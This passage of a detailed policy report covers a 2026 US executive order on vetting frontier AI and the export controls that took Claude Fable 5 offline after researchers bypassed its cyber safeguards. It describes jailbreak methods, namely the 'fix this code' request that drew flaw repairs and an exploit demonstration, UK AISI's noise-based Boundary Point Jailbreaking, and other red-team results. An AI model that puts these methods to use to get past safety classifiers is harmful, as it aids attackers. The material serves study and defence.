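The administration argued for months about how to respond, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*. A draft order in May would have asked developers for up to 90 days of access before release. The White House planned a signing that month but called it off at the last moment. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The final version asks for up to 30 days. A news report on the blog asapdba also notes the reduction.

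The order does not mention Anthropic or the supply chain designation. Its opening section, as printed in the Federal Register, still rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and praises the removal of earlier rules, then adds that advanced AI creates new national security concerns. The order requests the model itself, where Biden's order had required reports, but it does not compel developers to do anything.

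### The classified benchmark

The order gave several agencies, led by the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the level of these capabilities at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Biden's order and SB 53 based their thresholds on training compute, but this one depends on what a model can do, so a model that cost little to train can qualify. Because the threshold considers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

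The director of the NSA makes the "determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Grammatically, the "determination" is the setting of the threshold. A later clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets the designation, but doesn't name the official who answers. Commentary on the order, including Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, generally treats the NSA director as deciding both matters, which is the most natural way for the system to work.

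A developer cannot opt out of being designated, though it can refuse the next step, which is to hand over the model. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA decides through a test "you can’t see or contest". The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn why its model qualified.

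Koopman is right about the wording, but a designation has little direct effect. The order attaches no duty or penalty to it, and the NSA would normally need the developer's help to run and test an unreleased model. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless describes the framework as voluntary with "mandatory implications". A company may find it hard to decline if it wants federal contracts or worries about being treated as Anthropic was in February.

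There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. The tests may involve flaws that nobody has repaired, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats all companies alike, which is a serious weakness when the government running the system was fighting one of the leading developers in court.

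### When the 30 days begin

Law firms and news reports disagree about whether the government's 30 days of access come before a model's public release or before its release to selected partners. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, for example, describes access "before broader distribution". The order's text puts the period before the partners' access, because developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model "to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government also counts as a trusted partner.

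Because the 30 days come before the release to partners, the government's head start over the public can be longer than 30 days. If a developer gives a model to partners six weeks before the public release, the government could have it more than ten weeks before the public does. If the 90 days in the May draft ran up to the public release, the final order may have shortened the head start much less than the change from 90 days to 30 suggests. The order does not specify what happens if a developer skips the partners and releases a model directly to the public, but the sensible reading is that the 30 days then come before the public release.

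Giving the government access first can delay defenders' work. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos internally on 24 February, and many partners had the model several weeks before the announcement on 7 April. A full 30 days of government access before partners received the model would probably have delayed their repairs. However, the order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer could offer less.

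Developers can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners. When officials objected to Anthropic's list in April, there was no published procedure for doing so. The framework gives officials a regular way to influence such a list if the developer agrees to take part.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Companies can find software flaws faster than people can repair them. If 50 companies scan the same open-source program, its few maintainers may receive 50 reports of one bug while a more dangerous bug waits. The order therefore told the Treasury to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse would coordinate the scanning to avoid duplicate work. It would also confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which need repair first, and help distribute the repairs. The deadline was 2 July, according to the Congressional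 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

A separate provision directed CISA to make it easier for state and local authorities, and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Glasswing had started mainly with large technology companies, which already employ many security experts.

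The clearinghouse is itself a risk, because a shared list of unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief. Unrepaired flaws can also help the NSA spy on foreign networks, and the order does not specify whether the agency may use what it learns from the clearinghouse for that purpose.

### The clause on licensing

Section 3, which contains the benchmark and the framework, ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Officials cannot rely on the section to forbid a release because a company refused early access or because they disliked what they found.

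The limit covers only that section, and section 5 expressly preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer would need some other law to challenge an official who treated the framework as compulsory. Later in June, the Commerce Department used one of these preserved powers, export control, to restrict Claude Fable 5.

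## The export-control order against Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order on early access. Both were offline by Friday night. The two products share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards.

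### From the Amazon report to the letter

Officials were already worried about who could use Mythos. They had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, but Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The White House threatened Anthropic with export controls over such a customer about two weeks before imposing them, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company's access, though a person close to Anthropic said it had not needed a threat to do so. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

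Amazon then tested Fable 5. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to damage the product. Its researchers bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber abilities of all frontier models.

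A person familiar with Amazon's discussions gave Politico a slightly different version, in which the company was answering a government request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, but does not name them.

On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide what to do. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that officials had asked the NSA to look at Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Officials then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They said they heard he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said officials first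 asked for Amodei around noon and were speaking to him within 75 minutes.

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. Amodei joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. He argued that the bypass was specific and much less serious than one that removed all the safeguards, but did not persuade them.

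The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreigner in the United States, according to the extract published by News Times (2026). Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. By about 10 pm Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer.

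The order applied only to foreigners, but officials apparently wanted the models withdrawn from Americans too. A US official later said Amodei had called Lutnick after reading the letter and realising the models would have to go offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the jailbreak?

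David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump and was previously his AI czar, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) sets out his account. Anthropic answered some of his claims in its own statements and others through unnamed people close to the company.

| Point in dispute | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it |
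|---|---|---|
| The launch | Anthropic failed to "honor" the June executive order | It gave notice several times and received explicit approval |
| The request | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model; Amodei refused both | Take the models down within 90 minutes; it never refused to resolve the problem |
| The evidence | A trusted partner's findings, which the NSA had seen | Only verbal evidence from the government, and no details in the letter |
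| The danger | The bypass gave access to what Anthropic itself treated as a cyberweapon | The bypass was narrow and other public models could do the same |

Much of the argument over whether Anthropic refused to act may be about what counts as a refusal. A person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's first response was that "this is not a real issue". Anthropic also played down the finding in its public statement and kept the models online until the letter arrived, so it did decline to withdraw them voluntarily. It has not been proven that it also declined to repair the bypass. If the deadline really was 90 minutes, Anthropic hardly had a choice, since nobody could have trained and tested a new safety classifier in that time. The repair that officials eventually accepted took about two weeks.

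The complaint about the executive order is weaker. The order was a week old and voluntary, and agencies still had most of their 60 days to set up the review process, so Anthropic could not have completed it. Anthropic also says the US government helped to red-team Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Officials could still reasonably have wanted the company to wait, but they could have said so when Anthropic told them the release date. A source close to Anthropic said they raised no objection. The published accounts do not support the stronger claim that officials gave "explicit approval" with details of who gave it or what it covered.

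Sacks had a better point about Anthropic's warnings. The company had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and according to Sacks it had lobbied the government to regulate it as a cyberweapon. It could hardly be surprised that officials took seriously a report of a way past the same model's safeguards. The two sides disagreed on the technical question of whether Amazon's method actually exposed the model's dangerous abilities.

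Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence describes what the government gave the company, not everything the company knew. Amazon had already notified Anthropic, and in its statement that night Anthropic said it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. But it still had to guess which finding worried officials and what fix would satisfy them.

Officials also gave other reasons for the order. Albergotti (2026), citing a person familiar with the matter, reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, another official said the model should stay locked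 down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. A new classifier would deal with the jailbreak, but it would not remove a suspect customer or give agencies time to repair their systems. The letter gave no reason for the order, so outsiders could not tell which concern had decided the matter.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for the evidence on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, contains twelve questions, including whether other public models had the same ability and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.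 S&P Global (2026) reports that when a lawmaker asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said such assessments were CAISI's job. His answer does not show what CAISI had concluded by 12 June.

### How an export control reached a model on American servers

Export controls traditionally apply when something such as a machine, a program or technical drawings crosses a border. Fable 5's weights stayed on servers, and users only sent prompts and received answers. The Commerce Department treated giving someone this access as an export of the model.

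The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The government has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that these letters normally concern specific customers, so one covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

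The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to them as an export to their country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rule exists because people can take technical knowledge home with them. Commerce interpreted the rule to mean that a Canadian engineer in Boston on a temporary work visa could not send Fable 5 a prompt unless Anthropic had a licence. Green-card holders could use the model without one, because the rules do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons.

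Anthropic could see roughly where its users were, but it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once. Checking people who logged in directly would not have been enough, because other companies had built Fable 5 into their own software, and their foreign employees could reach it through coding tools or automated agents without opening an Anthropic account. Each mistake carried penalties, so the only safe way to comply was to switch the model off for everyone.

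The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the models. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation, section 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. A model that is very good at hacking would interest those services, but that does not obviously justify requiring a licence for people with no link to them, such as a nurse in Norway. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*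 (2026) found no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

The legal case depends heavily on what Commerce was controlling. Commerce could most easily defend treating the model's weights as controlled technology, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. However, the public never receives the weights, so a control on them would have affected some of Anthropic's staff and left Fable 5 online.

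The order's restriction on remote access is much harder to defend. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

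Commerce could answer that access to a model gives away more than access to ordinary software, because a rival can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this, which is known as "distillation". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the possibility of distillation probably should not make access a release of technology. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from them to the source code.

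A third theory is that the models' answers could count as technology under export rules, which define it as information needed to develop or use controlled items. Working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Rozenshtein considered this arguable, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and identified no controlled items that their answers would help make.

Legal opinion ranged from cautious to dismissive. Rozenshtein called the framework "facially plausible", but he wrote this on 15 June, before the letter became public. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who knew what the letter relied on, told Fortune that it was "on very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The government's case seems weakest on ordinary users' access, the part of the order that took Fable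 5 offline.

The four House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the 2018 act's process for identifying emerging technologies, which includes consultation between agencies and public notice. Kessler confirmed in July that there had been no review by other agencies and said that "is informed" letters did not need the sign-offs required for a licence. His reply explains how BIS uses such letters, but it doesn't fully answer the members' question, which was about a separate procedure in the act.

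Anthropic could apply for a licence or ask Commerce to reconsider, but Commerce had issued the order and would decide either request. Going to court was also difficult. The 2018 act exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual law for challenging federal agencies, so a challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

The first lawsuit over the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and has employees in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which sanctions law protects from some government controls. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the court had little left to rule on, and it remains unsettled whether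 a similar order against another model would be lawful.

### The talks and the return of the models

Anthropic negotiated, and it had a strong commercial reason to settle quickly because it had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday.

Later rounds went better and became more technical. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and could go through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Amodei's "hands-off role" reduced friction (Fortune, 2026). A source quoted by Axios insisted that nobody had replaced Amodei. According to a US official, Anthropic arrived wanting to prove it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate and it had to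 make more.

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the controls. Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) notes that the letter did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first. That makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than the safeguards on a public product.

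Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again from 1 July. Mythos 5 was still limited to a set of American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed which other partners should get it.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's immediate concession was a new safety classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards already in place when Commerce issued the order.

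The company also made four broader commitments:

- It would give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.
- It would quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it built in response, and take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws.
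- It would set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide computing power for government tests.
- It would work with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Some of this continued nearly two years of joint testing, but the promise of staff and computing power went well beyond what the executive order asked of developers. None of the published commitments gives officials a veto. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick described the bargain a little differently, writing that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for its models. He did not explain how this would work if the two sides disagreed about a release.

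The export-control order also made the process in the executive order less voluntary for other companies. Kessler told the House hearing that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A company that declined to take part could now reasonably fear a letter like the one Anthropic received.

### Was it retaliation?

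Anthropic was still fighting the Defense Department in court when the order arrived, so many people suspected it was a punishment, and officials' comments gave them more reason to. One official told Axios that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor", and that those who had wanted to give it a chance now felt it had "screwed us". A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak, a change of attitude might solve the problem. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. No other developer received such an order, although Jassy had said his concerns extended to all frontier models.

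Sacks said that anyone linking the order to the military dispute was wrong, and a White House official called the two matters completely unrelated. Events give this denial some support. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, not from a political opponent. The White House had spent the spring repairing relations with the company, and it lifted the controls within three weeks. An official also told Axios that Anthropic was treated differently because no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. That suggests the administration's concern was not confined to Anthropic, though OpenAI could agree before its launch and did not have to withdraw a product from customers.

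The federal judge who ruled against Anthropic's blacklisting in August wrote that an "empty invocation of national security" did not give officials unlimited power to punish the company, as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The ruling is a reason not to take the administration's denial on trust, but it concerned other decisions, not the export order.

The public evidence does not prove that officials set out to punish Anthropic. A sincere fear of the jailbreak could explain why they acted, though it explains less well why they allowed so little time and gave no written reasons. Distrust from the military dispute and the argument about Mythos customers probably made officials quicker to treat Anthropic's technical objections as defiance. The House members had asked for a comparison showing whether Commerce had judged rival models by the same standard, which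 would be the best test of whether officials meant to punish Anthropic.

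## How serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was

The officials who restricted Fable 5 thought Amazon had found a way to reach Mythos's hacking abilities, while Anthropic thought it had found another way to ask for bug fixes. The public has had to judge mostly from second-hand descriptions of Amazon's paper, and nearly everyone who described it had a stake in the outcome.

### What Amazon's researchers did

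The most detailed description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first programme to reward people for reporting flaws. Anthropic showed her the researchers' paper privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and added new code containing flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. When they then asked the models to "fix this code", Fable 5 produced repairs. The researchers took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing those repairs.

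A repair also reveals the flaw it fixes, and Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, points out that an attacker could use the same request to find weaknesses in a program. A script that tests a repair can also come close to an exploit, because it may try the original attack again to check that it no longer works.

Moussouris calls this ordinary defensive work. Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that Amazon's concerns centred on such "proofs of concept", according to people familiar with those concerns. Defenders write them too, but an attacker can use one as a starting point.

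Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported a much larger claim from the government's side, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the "full cyber abilities" of the stronger model. The public descriptions of Amazon's paper do not support this. Amazon's researchers apparently got nothing from Fable 5 like the unknown flaws and complete attacks that had made Mythos alarming. The other five companies may have found more, but their results are not public.

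Moussouris was not neutral, because Anthropic had chosen her and she signed an open letter against the controls. But she told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her, and she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said officials saw her as a "radical Democrat", which does not rebut anything she wrote about the paper.

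### The same tasks on weaker models

Anthropic later gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. It says that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested could write the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

Anthropic ran this comparison itself and needed this outcome, but the result is plausible. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, also told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

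However, the comparison doesn't show what Fable 5 would do with tasks too hard for Haiku 4.5. A model may have learned about a publicly known flaw in training, and a flaw planted for a test may be easy to spot. A better test would be to give Fable 5 a program with a flaw that only Mythos 5 can find, ask it to "fix this code", and check whether it repairs the flaw. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement doesn't describe such a test.

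Anthropic also says that the technique involved only "routine defensive cybersecurity work", which seems at odds with its own rules for what Fable 5 should block. Those rules class repairing simple or already identified flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. But they class exploit development as high-risk work that Anthropic aims to block. The single demonstration therefore seems to belong in the high-risk group, even if a much weaker model could have written the same code.

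### What the repair achieved

CyberScoop reported the new classifier's block rate as 99.9%, but Anthropic had said only that it was above 99%. The difference matters if an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once at a 99% block rate, and about a 10% chance at 99.9%. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

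The figure also covers only the technique in Amazon's report, not other ways of asking for a repair. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's comparison could identify the same flaws. If that comparison is right, blocking the requests did little to keep these flaws from an attacker. It would help mainly where Fable 5 could have found something that Opus 4.8 could not.

Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of Fable 5's return, users complained that it handled coding tasks less freely and blocked basic biology questions. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, but she was right about the weakening. She added in Luta Security's *Fable 5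 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most of the organisations affected will never qualify for access to Mythos.

CAISI could give the most independent assessment of the repair because it has no product to sell. But the source for its praise of the old and new safeguards is Anthropic's announcement, which includes none of CAISI's test results.

### What other red-teamers found in 2026

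UK AISI got past Fable 5's safeguards before Amazon did, and before the model launched. Its findings appeared in the model's system card on 9 June, three days before the export-control order. This year's main results look contradictory because the testers were attacking different targets.

| Test | Target and subject | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's study, January | Claude Sonnet 4.5; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 1,736 hours in total | No universal jailbreak; one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions |
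| UK AISI, April | GPT-5.5; cyber | Six hours | A universal jailbreak that also worked on multi-step tasks |
| UK AISI, before the June launch | Fable 5; cyber | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Public bounty, up to 5 June | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's; cyber | About 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
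| Private bounty, up to June | Fable 5; cyber | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |

The January study did not test cyber requests. Its classifiers guarded a subject that few people ask about, so they could be strict and still refuse only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, as Cunningham and colleagues reported. Cyber classifiers have to separate attacks from everyday programming. The subject also affects how long safeguards take to break. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the time at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

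Total hours can also be misleading, because skill and tools matter more. In the same January study, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in an earlier version of the system, which took considerable effort and automated tools.

UK AISI published one such automated method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, in February. If a model refuses every attempt, an attacker can't tell which one came closest to working. The method solves this by distorting a batch of forbidden requests with random noise until some get through. The attacker uses the share that gets through as a score and adjusts the text added to the requests to raise it, then reduces the noise and repeats until the attack works on undistorted requests. CNAS argues that the method began a new period in which jailbreaks are easier to find.

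People in Anthropic's bounties could not attack in this way because they had no automated access to the model. They also could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and Anthropic acknowledges both limits in the system card. But Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, tried the new method for about five days on safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. It got some answers to single questions but found no universal jailbreak. In another approach, it spent five days adapting an attack it had developed on an earlier version of the safeguards, and got the model to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

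Anthropic's automated attacker, which could back up and try again when blocked, completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks against Fable 5 and 57% against Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards. This suggests the new safeguards were a real improvement, although Anthropic also used automated attackers to train them.

UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version, according to The Decoder. For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on one chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's system card by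 the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI said it had reproduced and countered those specific attacks.

### Was there a universal jailbreak of Fable 5?

On 30 June Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. That is compatible with UK AISI's findings only if "universal" is defined strictly. In the system card, a universal jailbreak unblocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously". The tasks Anthropic set its testers included whole operations such as writing ransomware or taking over a target system.

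UK AISI took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting security flaws. After about two more days, its red-teamers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack as an agent. They could not reliably get it to complete a long attack, though they were still modifying the jailbreak and thought it might eventually succeed. The jailbreak seems to have worked across a broad range of subjects, but only for a limited amount of work.

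Anthropic's January study defined a universal jailbreak more loosely, as one that consistently works on most of the test questions in one field. UK AISI's technique for single questions might have met that definition, but the institute did not publish the technique's success rate or call the jailbreak universal. It also warned against using the time it took to compare Fable 5 with other models, so the six hours for GPT-5.5 do not prove that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker.

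Anthropic's claim is therefore defensible under its own definition, but the June announcement alone would probably give readers too favourable an impression. The company had said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but for single questions they lasted a few hours.

UK AISI's result was arguably more concerning than Amazon's, because its red-teamers got help with plainly offensive requests. Amazon's technique was also worrying, because anyone could type it.

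The meaning of "jailbreak" was also in dispute. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives from Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help.

### Two standards for judging a bypass

Stamos's open letter, which nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed, judged the bypass by its marginal risk. The signatories wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Attackers could get the same help from other models, including Chinese ones that a US order cannot reach. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 protected nobody from the technique and deprived defenders of a useful tool. This standard also gives officials a clear test, which is to run the same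 tasks on other models and measure what the jailbreak adds.

The claim that rivals had caught up had some support. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of hacking puzzles. But the claim is weaker for writing exploits. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards taking over Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5 completed an average of 10.75 of 16 steps, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8 and 4.44 for GPT-5.5.

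Under the rival standard, any bypass is evidence that the safeguards can fail. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. Anthropic considered Fable 5 safe to release because its classifiers consistently caught cyber tasks and passed them to Opus 4.8, so an attacker would gain nothing over using Opus 4.8 directly. But a request as simple as "fix this code" could get past the classifiers.

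The barrier protected a substantial capability. Opus 4.8 scored 78% at reproducing known flaws from a description, close to Mythos 5's 84%. But when Anthropic asked the models to turn crashes in Firefox into working exploits, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 9% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 88%. Researchers who discover a gap in the safeguards may not test how far it extends, so officials who waited for proof that someone could reach the exploit-writing ability might first see it in an attack.

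A plain request like "Fix this code" may also be more useful to an attacker than a complicated jailbreak, because it should not make the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two complicated jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 and found that its score on hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other, because the model had to work through fragments and disguised language.

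An administration official told Axios that the government did not view other models as national security threats. That position makes sense if officials were judging the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block, but it is harder to defend if they were judging what Amazon's researchers had obtained.

This standard is too broad if officials apply it strictly. Every developer's safeguards fail sometimes, so officials would have a reason to withdraw any model that relies on safeguards to block dangerous abilities. Fable 5's safeguards were never complete. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench on the model with the safeguards on, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. Under a sensible version of the standard, officials would ask how much more likely a small bypass makes a large one.

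### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose testers choose 100 attack tasks and count how many a moderately skilled attacker can complete with different kinds of help.

| Help available | Tasks completed (invented) |
|---|---|
| No model | 10 |
| An older public model | 45 |
| The new model, jailbroken | 50 |
| The new model, unrestricted | 85 |

The jailbreak lets the attacker complete 50 tasks, compared with 10 without any model, so it looks serious by that measure. But the older model already lets the attacker complete 45, so withdrawing the new model would achieve little as long as the older one remained available. The comparison with the unrestricted model, which would allow 85, shows how well the safeguards held. They were protecting the 40 tasks beyond the older model's reach, and the jailbreak unlocked five of them, or one-eighth.

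Anthropic compared Fable 5 with older and rival models, so it was looking at the five extra tasks that the jailbreak provides directly. A supporter of the rival standard would worry about the other 35 that a complete bypass would add. Suppose the discovery led officials to raise their estimate of the chance of a complete bypass in the next few months from 5% to 20%. A complete bypass would give attackers 40 more tasks than the older model, so the extra 15 percentage points represent an expected gain of six tasks, which is more than the jailbreak's direct gain of five. If the discovery raised the chance only from 5% to 6%, the expected gain would be 0.4 tasks, and officials could largely ignore it.

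How serious the jailbreak seems can also depend on the choice of tasks. If all 100 tasks were as easy as those in Amazon's paper appear to have been, the older model, the jailbroken model and the unrestricted model might each complete 95. The jailbreak would then look as if it added nothing, even if it helped with harder tasks.

### The reported demand for an unhackable model

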